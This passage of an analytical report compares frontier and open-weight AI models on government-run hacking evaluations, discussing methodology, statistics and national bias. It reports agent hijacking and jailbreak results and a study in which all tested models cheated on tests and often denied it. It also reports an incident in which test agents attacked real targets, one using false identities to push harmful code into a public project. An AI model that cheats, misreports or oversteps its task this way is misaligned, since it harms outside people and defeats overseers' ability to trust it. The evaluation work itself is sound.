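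AISI published *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* in July 2025 to make this work more systematic. It acknowledged that elicitation was "part science, part craft" and that methods often transferred poorly from one model or task to another. The protocol's checklist requires researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study and decide in advance how they will analyse the results. They must keep test tasks out of the data they use for tuning, and report techniques that failed as well as those that worked. They must also look for and fix serious faults, such as a model being unable to use its tools.

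The protocol makes it easier to see what the testers did for each model, but a tester could follow every step and still spend two weeks on one company's model and two days on another's. The protocol suggests a way to limit this difference, because AISI also uses elicitation to imitate attackers with different levels of skill, knowledge and computing power. A tester could set a level in advance, such as a competent programmer with one week and $1,000, and put that same effort into every model, even though the conditions would differ between models.

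Tuning also uses up test material. The network's guide suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping 20% to 30% for the final score. Of Cybench's 40 tasks, that would leave only 8 to 12, so chance would have a large effect on the ranking. The guide treats this split as a rule of thumb, and testers with thousands of questions can keep a larger share for the final score.

The best solution is often to publish both the scores with a common scaffold and the scores after testers have spent equal effort on each model. If the same model leads in both, the ranking probably doesn't depend on the set-up. If the order changes, either the two models are close or one needs more skilled handling, which a single score per model would not show.

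### What the institutes have not settled

The network met in San Diego in December 2025 and in Seoul in July 2026, and AISI described open questions in evaluation after both meetings. The network's guide, also from July, lists some of them as unresolved, including whether cheaper tests that use less computing power count as good practice and which steps a tester with little money should put first. These questions affect comparisons because a small institute that cannot afford 50 million tokens per attempt may understate the newest models' abilities most.

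Another open question is how to measure whether a model recognises a test when it does not mention it. A model that behaves better when tested would look safer than a rival that behaves the same way everywhere. In the joint exercise, Model A seemed to recognise the simulation in at least two English tasks and Model B in at least five, but the testers could count only cases where the models mentioned it in writing.

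AISI also wants to know whether it can predict high-budget results from lower-budget runs, and whether the link between human working time and tokens holds outside hacking and software. Until it has answers, institutes will have to do long runs to find out where a model's score stops rising.

The guide leaves out safeguard tests and the interpretation of results, which are also part of governments' work, and it refers readers to other sources on the special problems of testing agents. The network's members have therefore agreed most fully on question-and-answer tests, but the comparisons that matter most for security involve agents and jailbreaks.

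### What a published comparison should state

The network's guide asks testers to record the model's version, its provider, the test code and every setting. AISI has called for testers to publish their limits on tokens, time and cost. Together with the effects measured above, this suggests that readers should look for the following:

- the exact version of each model, the date of the test, who ran the model, and whether its safeguards were on
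- the scaffold and tools, and how much time the testers spent adapting them to each model
- the token budget, and whether scores were still rising when the models reached it
- the number of tasks and attempts, the scoring rule and the margin of error
- whether the tasks were private, and how the testers looked for cheating, refusals and faults in the test environment
- who or what graded the answers, and how often the grader agreed with people on each model's answers

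## 2025 to 2026: named comparisons of open-weight models

A tester can specify an open-weight model more exactly than one that runs on its developer's computers, because the downloaded parameters never change and the tester chooses the hardware and settings. Other people can repeat the public parts of the test years later, and the developer doesn't have to agree to any of this. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American institute downloaded models made by two Chinese companies, Z.ai and DeepSeek, from the model-sharing website Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers.

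The most likely reason institutes withheld names in 2024 was the risk that an offended company would refuse access to its next model. Open weights removed that risk. Several of the leading open-weight models come from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, Chinese companies that had no testing agreements with the institutes to withdraw from. Naming a badly protected open-weight model also helped criminals less than naming a closed one would, because anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can remove its refusals.

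President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to study Chinese frontier models and publish its evaluations. CAISI cited this directive when it released the first evaluation on 30 September 2025.

### DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in 2025

The September report compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss. CAISI ran 19 benchmarks, including private ones it built with universities and other federal agencies. The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's strongest, on almost every benchmark.

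The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking. CAISI wrote that the best American model solved over 20% more tasks, while the security news site iHLS put the figure at up to 80%. Both can be right, because they are relative differences on different tests. In December 2025 CAISI published scores for several of the same models beside those of Kimi K2 Thinking, a new open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Five of its eight tests gave these percentages:

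| Test | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (maths) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |

Opus 4 solved 22% more of the software tasks than V3.1, and GPT-5 solved 84% more of the Cybench tasks.

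CAISI's headline comparison was between DeepSeek and whichever American model scored highest on each test, which gave American models several chances to beat it. Comparisons with individual models were closer. Across the eight tests in the December table, V3.1 outscored Opus 4 on three and gpt-oss on six. gpt-oss, its closest American counterpart because anyone can download either model, led only on the two hacking tests. The September results support the claim that the best closed American models were ahead, but not that American models were better in general.

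The gap was wider on security. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those running on American frontier models. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

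CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. It later ran a larger version of this test on Kimi K2 Thinking, which agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when tested in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI warned that these scores can't be compared with September's, because it had added questions.

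### How CAISI turns scores into months

In May 2026, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a new open-weight model, was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results showed it performing level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five subjects: hacking, software, science, maths and abstract reasoning. Its estimate of the lag drew on 16 benchmarks and 35 models. To combine the results it borrowed item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate pupils' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

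p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks, giving equal weight to each subject. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI then converts ability into points like chess ratings, where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

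DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, the scoring formula gives Opus 4.6 about a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 about a 93% chance.

The last step is to find when the best American models performed at the level of DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-5, released in August 2025, performed about as well as V4 Pro, which came out eight months later. CAISI also fitted a trend line through each country's best models over time, and the American line ran roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one. The trend lines make the estimate less dependent on any one unusual model.

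The margin of error on DeepSeek's score was 28 points. If the American frontier rose from about 800 points in August 2025 to 999 in February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, it gained about 33 points a month, so the margin equals a little less than a month of progress either way. The choice of tests matters more. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on one science test (74% to 72%) and one of the maths tests (97% to 92%), but trailed on hacking (32% to 46%) and abstract reasoning (46% to 63%). The hacking score is an estimate from a subset of the tasks. An institute that tested only maths would have found almost no lag.

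CAISI attributed its disagreement with DeepSeek partly to the choice of tests. It had committed to its benchmarks in advance, while DeepSeek chose which ones to report. CAISI also used tests that developers were unlikely to have seen. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On the public SWE-bench Verified, they scored 74% and 79%. The wider gap on PortBench could mean that answers to the public test had leaked, or that DeepSeek V4 Pro is weaker at the work PortBench requires.

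In July, CAISI applied the same method to GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released on 16 June. The model matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and Opus 4.6, from February, in hacking. The lag was therefore six months overall and four months in hacking.

### AISI's estimate for hacking

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months AISI had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

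AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 private hacking tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Eighteen of the tasks suited a technical person with little security knowledge, 25 an apprentice, 19 an experienced practitioner and eight an expert. AISI also ran each model ten times on cyber ranges such as The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens per run. For each open-weight model, it looked for a closed model with similar results and counted the months between their releases.

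The two institutes' estimates for the two models were these:

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI, five subjects | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, 70 hacking tasks | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, The Last Ones | Worse than Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Probably over 7 months |
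| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, 70 hacking tasks | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, The Last Ones | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |

The upper figure of seven months comes from GLM-5.2 on the range. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on that test than Sonnet 4.5, which was not a frontier model and was already seven months old, so DeepSeek's lag there was probably longer than seven months. The headline figure describes the best open-weight model, which is the right one to use when assessing what an attacker can download.

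CAISI and AISI used different hacking tasks, and both matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6. That agreement is better evidence for the four-month figure than either result alone.

AISI said its setup probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to bring out their best performance. It treated the ranges as weaker evidence than the 70 tasks, since there were fewer of them and it couldn't tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. To check the effect of the token limit, it also ran its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

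Comparing AISI's published estimates from December 2025 and July 2026 would not reveal the narrowing. In December, AISI used outside data to put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, almost the same as July's four to seven. But its own hacking tests had been showing a gap of six to ten months, which it did not publish until July. AISI could measure the change only because it had kept the 70 tasks the same.

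During the lag, defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses. But the figure measures how long ago closed models passed today's open-weight level, and open-weight models could take more or less time than that to reach today's closed level. The capabilities of the best closed models jumped in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

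### What the same ability costs

AISI also compared costs, using only tasks that both models in a pair solved on every attempt. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. A 100-million-token run on a range cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices, although it ran the open-weight models through other providers.

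CAISI found a much smaller price difference when it compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model of similar overall ability. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. AISI's comparison used Opus 4.5, which had been a leading model and was priced like one, so it partly measured how quickly such prices become uncompetitive. Judging how much downloadable models add to the danger also requires knowing what the cheapest closed model of the same ability costs, though that model may refuse to help with an attack.

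The result had changed since September 2025, when CAISI found that an American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports that the way the model was hosted limited them to a few hacking tests.

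One was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The final stage is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The other test was The Last Ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives more exact ExploitBench scores than the assessment's text:

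| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Vulnerabilities taken to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average steps completed on The Last Ones, of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole range in one of its ten attempts. Two closed models had done so in six and seven of ten. One success in ten shows that Kimi K3 can finish the attack, but its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. They added that the range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and that its designers built in a route to the end. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop any of this work.

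The result of zero in 41 is firmer. If Kimi K3 could reach arbitrary code execution on 7% of such vulnerabilities, it would fail all 41 about one time in 20, so its true rate is probably below 7%.

The assessment gives no lag in months, so readers can only estimate one from a trend chart. Kimi K3's position on that chart is based on ExploitBench alone, while the other models' positions are based on more tests. Conditions may also have changed between reports, because two weeks earlier CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% (± 0.9 points) on the same benchmark.

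Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, which made a fuller test possible. In late November, UK AISI's *Blog* listed neither a fuller test nor a newer estimate of the lag.

### The charge of national bias

A critic could object that governments name foreign rivals and shield domestic firms, and that reports like CAISI's serve trade policy. The American commerce secretary's introduction to the DeepSeek report supports this objection. Howard Lutnick called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Hong Kong's South China Morning Post quoted the phrase in *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). Lutnick's department houses CAISI, promotes American exports and controls sales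 of advanced chips to China.

Parts of the DeepSeek report had more to do with competition than with safety. CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025, which shows market share rather than risk. On political narratives, it reported findings only on those of the Chinese Communist Party, a test on which Chinese models were always likely to do worst.

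The timing of CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro can also look convenient. On 23 April 2026 a White House memorandum accused foreign companies of distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and claimed that the resulting models only "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". Eight days later CAISI reported much the same about DeepSeek V4 Pro. The security researcher Noah Lebovic disputed the memorandum in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (2026), citing the hacking skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample. CAISI's July report on the next version, GLM-5.2, partly supports him, since it found a shorter lag in hacking than overall.

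In July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. The news outlet The Decoder suggested that this could explain Kimi K3's weak hacking scores, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests and a model distilled from Fable would have few examples to learn from. The institutes' assessment did not mention distillation.

The institutes have a reasonable defence. AISI argues for watching open-weight models because nobody can recall them, and this applies to models from any country. It also described their benefits, such as privacy, low cost and research that needs access to the weights. CAISI published its settings and took steps to treat the Chinese models fairly. It reproduced some of Z.ai's and DeepSeek's own scores to check for faults in its setup, and used Z.ai's recommended prompt on the maths tests. Without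 that prompt, scores would have been 5% to 10% lower.

CAISI also reported some favourable findings about GLM-5.2. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model, and it refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. CAISI also tailored attacks to each model, and GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than other open-weight models but not for as long as the American closed models. However, it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models and never refused to help on ten exploit-writing tasks.

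CAISI's safeguard comparison favoured the American companies in one way. CAISI tested their models with the extra filters that the public versions have, and the Chinese models without any, as they would be if someone downloaded them. This is a fair test of what a criminal would face, but it doesn't show which company trained its model better to refuse.

### Tests by other people

Outside testers have mostly found gaps of a similar size. Several tested GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August 2026 after a two-week delay for extra safety testing. In Z.ai's own tests, the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities but trailed them at exploiting vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least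 once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports those results and NIST's estimate that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind. Barry, of the research group Epoch AI, found a longer lag for the same model in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. On this measure, the government's estimate was more favorable to the Chinese developer than the independent one.

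Anthropic reported a much smaller gap in ability, with GLM-5.3 producing working attacks in 12% of attempts and its own Mythos in 14%. Anthropic sells competing models and has an interest in showing that a downloadable rival is dangerous. On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute also published an evaluation of GLM-5.3. It found that the model's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

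Some security companies have found that Chinese models match or beat American ones. In June, tests by Semgrep and Graphistry put GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at finding vulnerabilities and investigating attacks, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). In November, the Israeli company A Security tested two Chinese models against five from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted vulnerabilities in every run, while GLM-5.3 and the best closed model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, each averaged 86%. Each run had 14 vulnerabilities, so DeepSeek led by only one. The test included no Anthropic model.

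These companies probably used the public versions of the closed models, whose safeguards can block hacking work. CAISI and AISI had those safeguards switched off for the Kimi K3 comparison, so both sets of results could be accurate. A company choosing a tool needs to know how the public version performs, while a government estimating the most a model could do needs results without the safeguards.

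The outside tests give little sign that the institutes scored Chinese models unfairly low. The charge of bias is stronger when applied to their choice of what to publish. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but its main published reports in 2025 and 2026 were about Chinese models. Those reports named American models only for comparison with a Chinese model, though readers could still see that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.8 by 70.5% to 48.4% on CAISI's capture-the-flag test.

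The Kimi K3 assessment gave even less detail. It reported separate scores for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 but averaged those of the leading American models, without naming them in its text. The average on ExploitBench was 76.2%. The highest score in CAISI's report two weeks earlier was 57.2%, for Mythos Preview, so at least one model in the average had done far better than any that CAISI had named. That same month, AISI's chart for The Last Ones showed GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI was willing to name American models beside Chinese ones, and neither institute explained why the joint assessment didn't name them.

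## 2026: named comparisons of closed models from rival companies

AISI had been publishing comparisons that named competing American models for four months when it helped write the Kimi K3 assessment. These models were closed, so AISI needed the companies' cooperation to test them with their safeguards off. Most of the comparisons were between Anthropic's models and OpenAI's.

### A simulated attack that no model could finish

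In March 2026 AISI published *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each model attempted The Last Ones and a second cyber range called Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Each doubling of the budget produced about the same amount of extra progress, as it had on AISI's shorter hacking tasks, and AISI found no budget at which this stopped.

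The seven were probably GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex from OpenAI, and Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 from Anthropic, because those are the oldest models on a chart that AISI published in April. None of them finished The Last Ones, so all seven would have scored zero if only finished attacks counted, but they differed in the average number of steps they completed.

Some of those averages come from very few runs. AISI gave Opus 4.6 ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each. It gave Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and the two Codex models only five runs at that budget, and it stopped GPT-4o and Sonnet 3.7 at 10 million tokens. With five runs, a single run that gets ten steps further than usual raises the average by two steps, so a gap of that size between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

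### Claude Mythos Preview in April

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It had five attempts at each task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI's July study of open-weight models used only eight expert tasks. If the April set was as small, results on a single task could change a model's score by up to 12.5 percentage points.

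Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. It failed to finish Cooling Tower, but it got stuck on the ordinary office-network part, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

Mythos Preview's three successes are good evidence that it was more capable on this range than Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had ten runs each at the same budget and never finished. If the three models were equally capable, all three successes would go to Mythos Preview only about 3% of the time. The result is much weaker evidence about real networks, which often have defenders that the range lacks.

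After this test, a government could not tell whether the ability came from something specific to Anthropic's model or would soon appear in every leading developer's models.

### GPT-5.5 and the second company

AISI published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 30 April, a little over three weeks after the Mythos announcement. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in two of ten runs and did better than Mythos Preview on a range of capture-the-flag tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI called GPT-5.5 the second model to solve one of its multi-step simulations from start to finish.

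Two successes in ten runs were enough to show that a second company's model could do the task at all, which was the question this time. A model does not get through 32 linked steps by luck, so one complete run would have shown it. Working out which company's model is better takes far more runs.

The second result also meant that a government could gain less by dealing with a single company. While only Anthropic had such a model, its decisions about access determined who had the ability. Once OpenAI had one too, restricting either company alone would leave the other as a source. Axios reported a similar effect for defenders, whose expected head start from Mythos was disappearing faster than they had thought.

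Having models from two companies finish the range also makes a testing error less likely. If only Claude had finished, the cause might have been a scaffold that happened to suit it, or a route through the network that Anthropic's training had covered by chance. Two companies with separate training data and engineers are unlikely to share that kind of accident. Both models could still have benefited from a weakness in the range, since they attacked the same one.

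### Two of ten or three of ten

In its May post on the pace of cyber progress, UK AISI reported that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. Axios had earlier attributed a figure of two in ten to the institute. AISI does not mention the earlier figure in the post or explain the change. It may have replaced a faulty run, let an interrupted one finish, or run a new set of ten. Three in ten is the better figure to cite because it is more recent and comes from AISI's own text.

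AISI was more open about the change to Mythos Preview's score. It explained that the higher score came from a newer checkpoint. The results for the two companies then stood like this:

| Model | Published | The Last Ones | Plausible true success rate | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | Not finished |
| GPT-5.5, first figure | April | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% | Not finished |
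| GPT-5.5, later figure | May | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | Not finished |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | 3 of 10 |

The fourth column gives 95% confidence intervals, which treat the ten runs as independent. Changing GPT-5.5's figure from two to three should barely affect what anyone believes about the model, but it changes the headline a reader could write from "Anthropic's model succeeds three times as often as OpenAI's" to "twice as often."

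### Why ten runs cannot rank two models

Neither headline would be safe, because two equally good models would produce a gap at least this wide about 37% of the time. That figure comes from Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing two small sets of successes and failures. Mythos Preview succeeded six times and GPT-5.5 three times, for a total of nine successes in 20 runs. If the models were equally good, those successes would be equally likely to fall on any nine of the 20 runs, and there are 167,960 ways to choose nine runs from 20. In 31,060 of them, or 18.5%, Mythos Preview has at least six of the nine successes. The chance of an equally lopsided result in GPT-5.5's favour is the same, which brings the total to about 37%.

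The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's two checkpoints, which also scored three and six. AISI was probably right that the newer one was stronger, since it also finished a range that the older one had failed to finish, but the scores on The Last Ones alone would not have established this.

With ten runs of each model, only an extreme split gives a clear ranking. Six successes against one would occur by chance about 6% of the time, just short of the usual 5% standard, and six against none about 1% of the time. If one model really succeeded 60% of the time and the other 30%, a tester would need nearly 50 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the $85 per run that AISI calculated for Anthropic's Opus models, 50 runs would cost about $4,250. Time is probably the tighter constraint, because testers often have only a short period with an unreleased model.

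The average number of steps completed uses more of the information in each run, since an attempt that fails at step 30 counts for more than one that fails at step 5. But steps differ in difficulty, and a model stuck at one hard step gets no credit for the steps after it. Averages also stop being useful when the range becomes too easy. The leading American models were already close to that point in July, when they averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps.

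### Cheating in both companies' models

Comparing these scores assumes that the models solved the tasks honestly. On 21 July AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which tests that assumption. It defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Models searched online for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, and probed the testing software for the answer. AISI had not prompted any model to cheat.

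The study covered GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, and Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview from Anthropic. All five tried to cheat at least some of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

AISI could not read every run by hand, so it used another language model to check the record of each one for attempts to cheat. The researchers revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it against cheating they had found themselves. The monitor can still miss cases, so AISI treats the cheating rates as lower bounds.

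The monitor may also have missed more attempts by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 than by the other models. It read each model's written reasoning as well as its actions, but AISI did not have full access to those two models' reasoning. If reasoning sometimes reveals an attempt that the actions alone do not, the monitor underestimated the rates for those two models by more than the others.

#### How far apart the rates are

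The gap between two models' cheating rates is less certain than it would be if every run were independent. In an invented example, two models each make 500 runs, and one cheats in 14% of them and the other in 8%. If the runs were independent, the six-point gap would have a margin of error of about four points, so the true gap would probably be between two and ten points.

But testers run each model many times on the same tasks, and runs on one task resemble each other. A model might take a shortcut almost every time on a task with a badly guarded solution file, while another task offers no shortcut. Suppose the 500 runs are ten attempts at each of 50 tasks. Statisticians correct for the resemblance by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the divisor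 is 3.7, so the 500 runs carry about as much information as 135 independent ones. The margin of error almost doubles, and the true gap could then be anywhere from about −1 to 13 points, so the model with the higher measured rate might not be the worse one.

This correction matters for predicting how the models would behave on new tasks. The simpler interval is good enough for comparing them on exactly these 50 tasks. Giving both models the same tasks also helps, because if both tend to misbehave on the same tasks, part of the variation cancels out in a task-by-task comparison.

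AISI suggested that cheating depends more on the details of each company's training, including training meant to make models follow their users' intentions, than on a model's ability. But five models are too few to rule out a link with ability. With five data points, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so even a fairly strong relationship could go undetected.

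#### Why it matters that both companies' models did it

As with jailbreaks, a failure that appears in both companies' models probably has a shared cause. Both companies train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, and a model can earn that reward with a shortcut nobody noticed. A government then has reason to ask all developers, including those it hasn't tested, how they detect the behaviour.

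Asking models whether they cheated is not enough to detect cheating, because they often failed to acknowledge it. They described it as wrong less than half of the time. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, wrote that most "would not admit it when asked", which is blunter than AISI's wording. Some models considered in their written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway, while others cheated without any written reasoning about it.

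The five models provide closer to two independent pieces of evidence than five, because models from the same company share much of their training. A shared failure could also come from the tester's mistakes. AISI found its most striking case in a task it had set up wrongly, leaving no honest solution, and such faults can push any company's model towards breaking the rules. But other groups had already seen models cheat in tests that AISI did not design, so AISI's mistakes can't be the whole explanation. AISI also reviews the transcripts behind its published scores by hand, and says that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated those scores.

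### The institute's own incident in July

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, a week after the study came out. Agents that were supposed to attack only a simulated network had acted against real people and organisations on the open internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI shut down the tests within about an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm.

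The exercise was a comparison in its own right. AISI was running seven models on an existing cyber range and a new one, 122 runs in all. It had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and it had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking activity in the public versions. The total of 19 unsanctioned actions divides up as follows:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
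|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

AISI gives a combined number of runs for the two named models and says that GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions occurred in one run. Subtracting that run leaves nine for Mythos 5.

Seventeen actions against two looks like a large difference between the companies, and the numbers of runs were too similar to explain it. Mythos 5 acted outside its instructions in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. If the runs were independent, a split this uneven would arise by chance about one time in 50.

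The runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. AISI says most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. If the nine runs amounted to three separate episodes, the comparison would be three in 43 against one in 35, and a gap at least that large would appear more than half the time between two equally well-behaved models. Some runs also had a faulty prompt, which led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI does not report whether both companies' models met that fault equally often.

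The evidence therefore suggests that Mythos 5 is the worse of the two, but does not settle it. The other five models have no recorded actions, but each had only about nine runs. A model that misbehaved in 5% of runs would complete nine runs without misbehaving 63% of the time.

OpenAI wrote in its account of the exercise that the task prompt named the networks the agents could attack but did not explicitly tell them how they could use the internet. AISI accepts that this may have contributed to the behaviour. Every model's instructions had the same gap, so it can help explain why the behaviour occurred but not why one company's model did it more.

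The result AISI published named both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it was more embarrassing than any in the institute's 2024 exercise. AISI continued to investigate the incident with the two companies, and on 23 October it published another post examining why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack on the software project.

After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, which interrupted the comparisons. AISI said in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated 1 October, that it could now resume most evaluation work, having tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring of tests. These changes are sensible, but they alter the test conditions, so models that AISI tested earlier with open internet access will need new runs before anyone can use them as reference models.

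### GPT-6 Astra beside earlier OpenAI models

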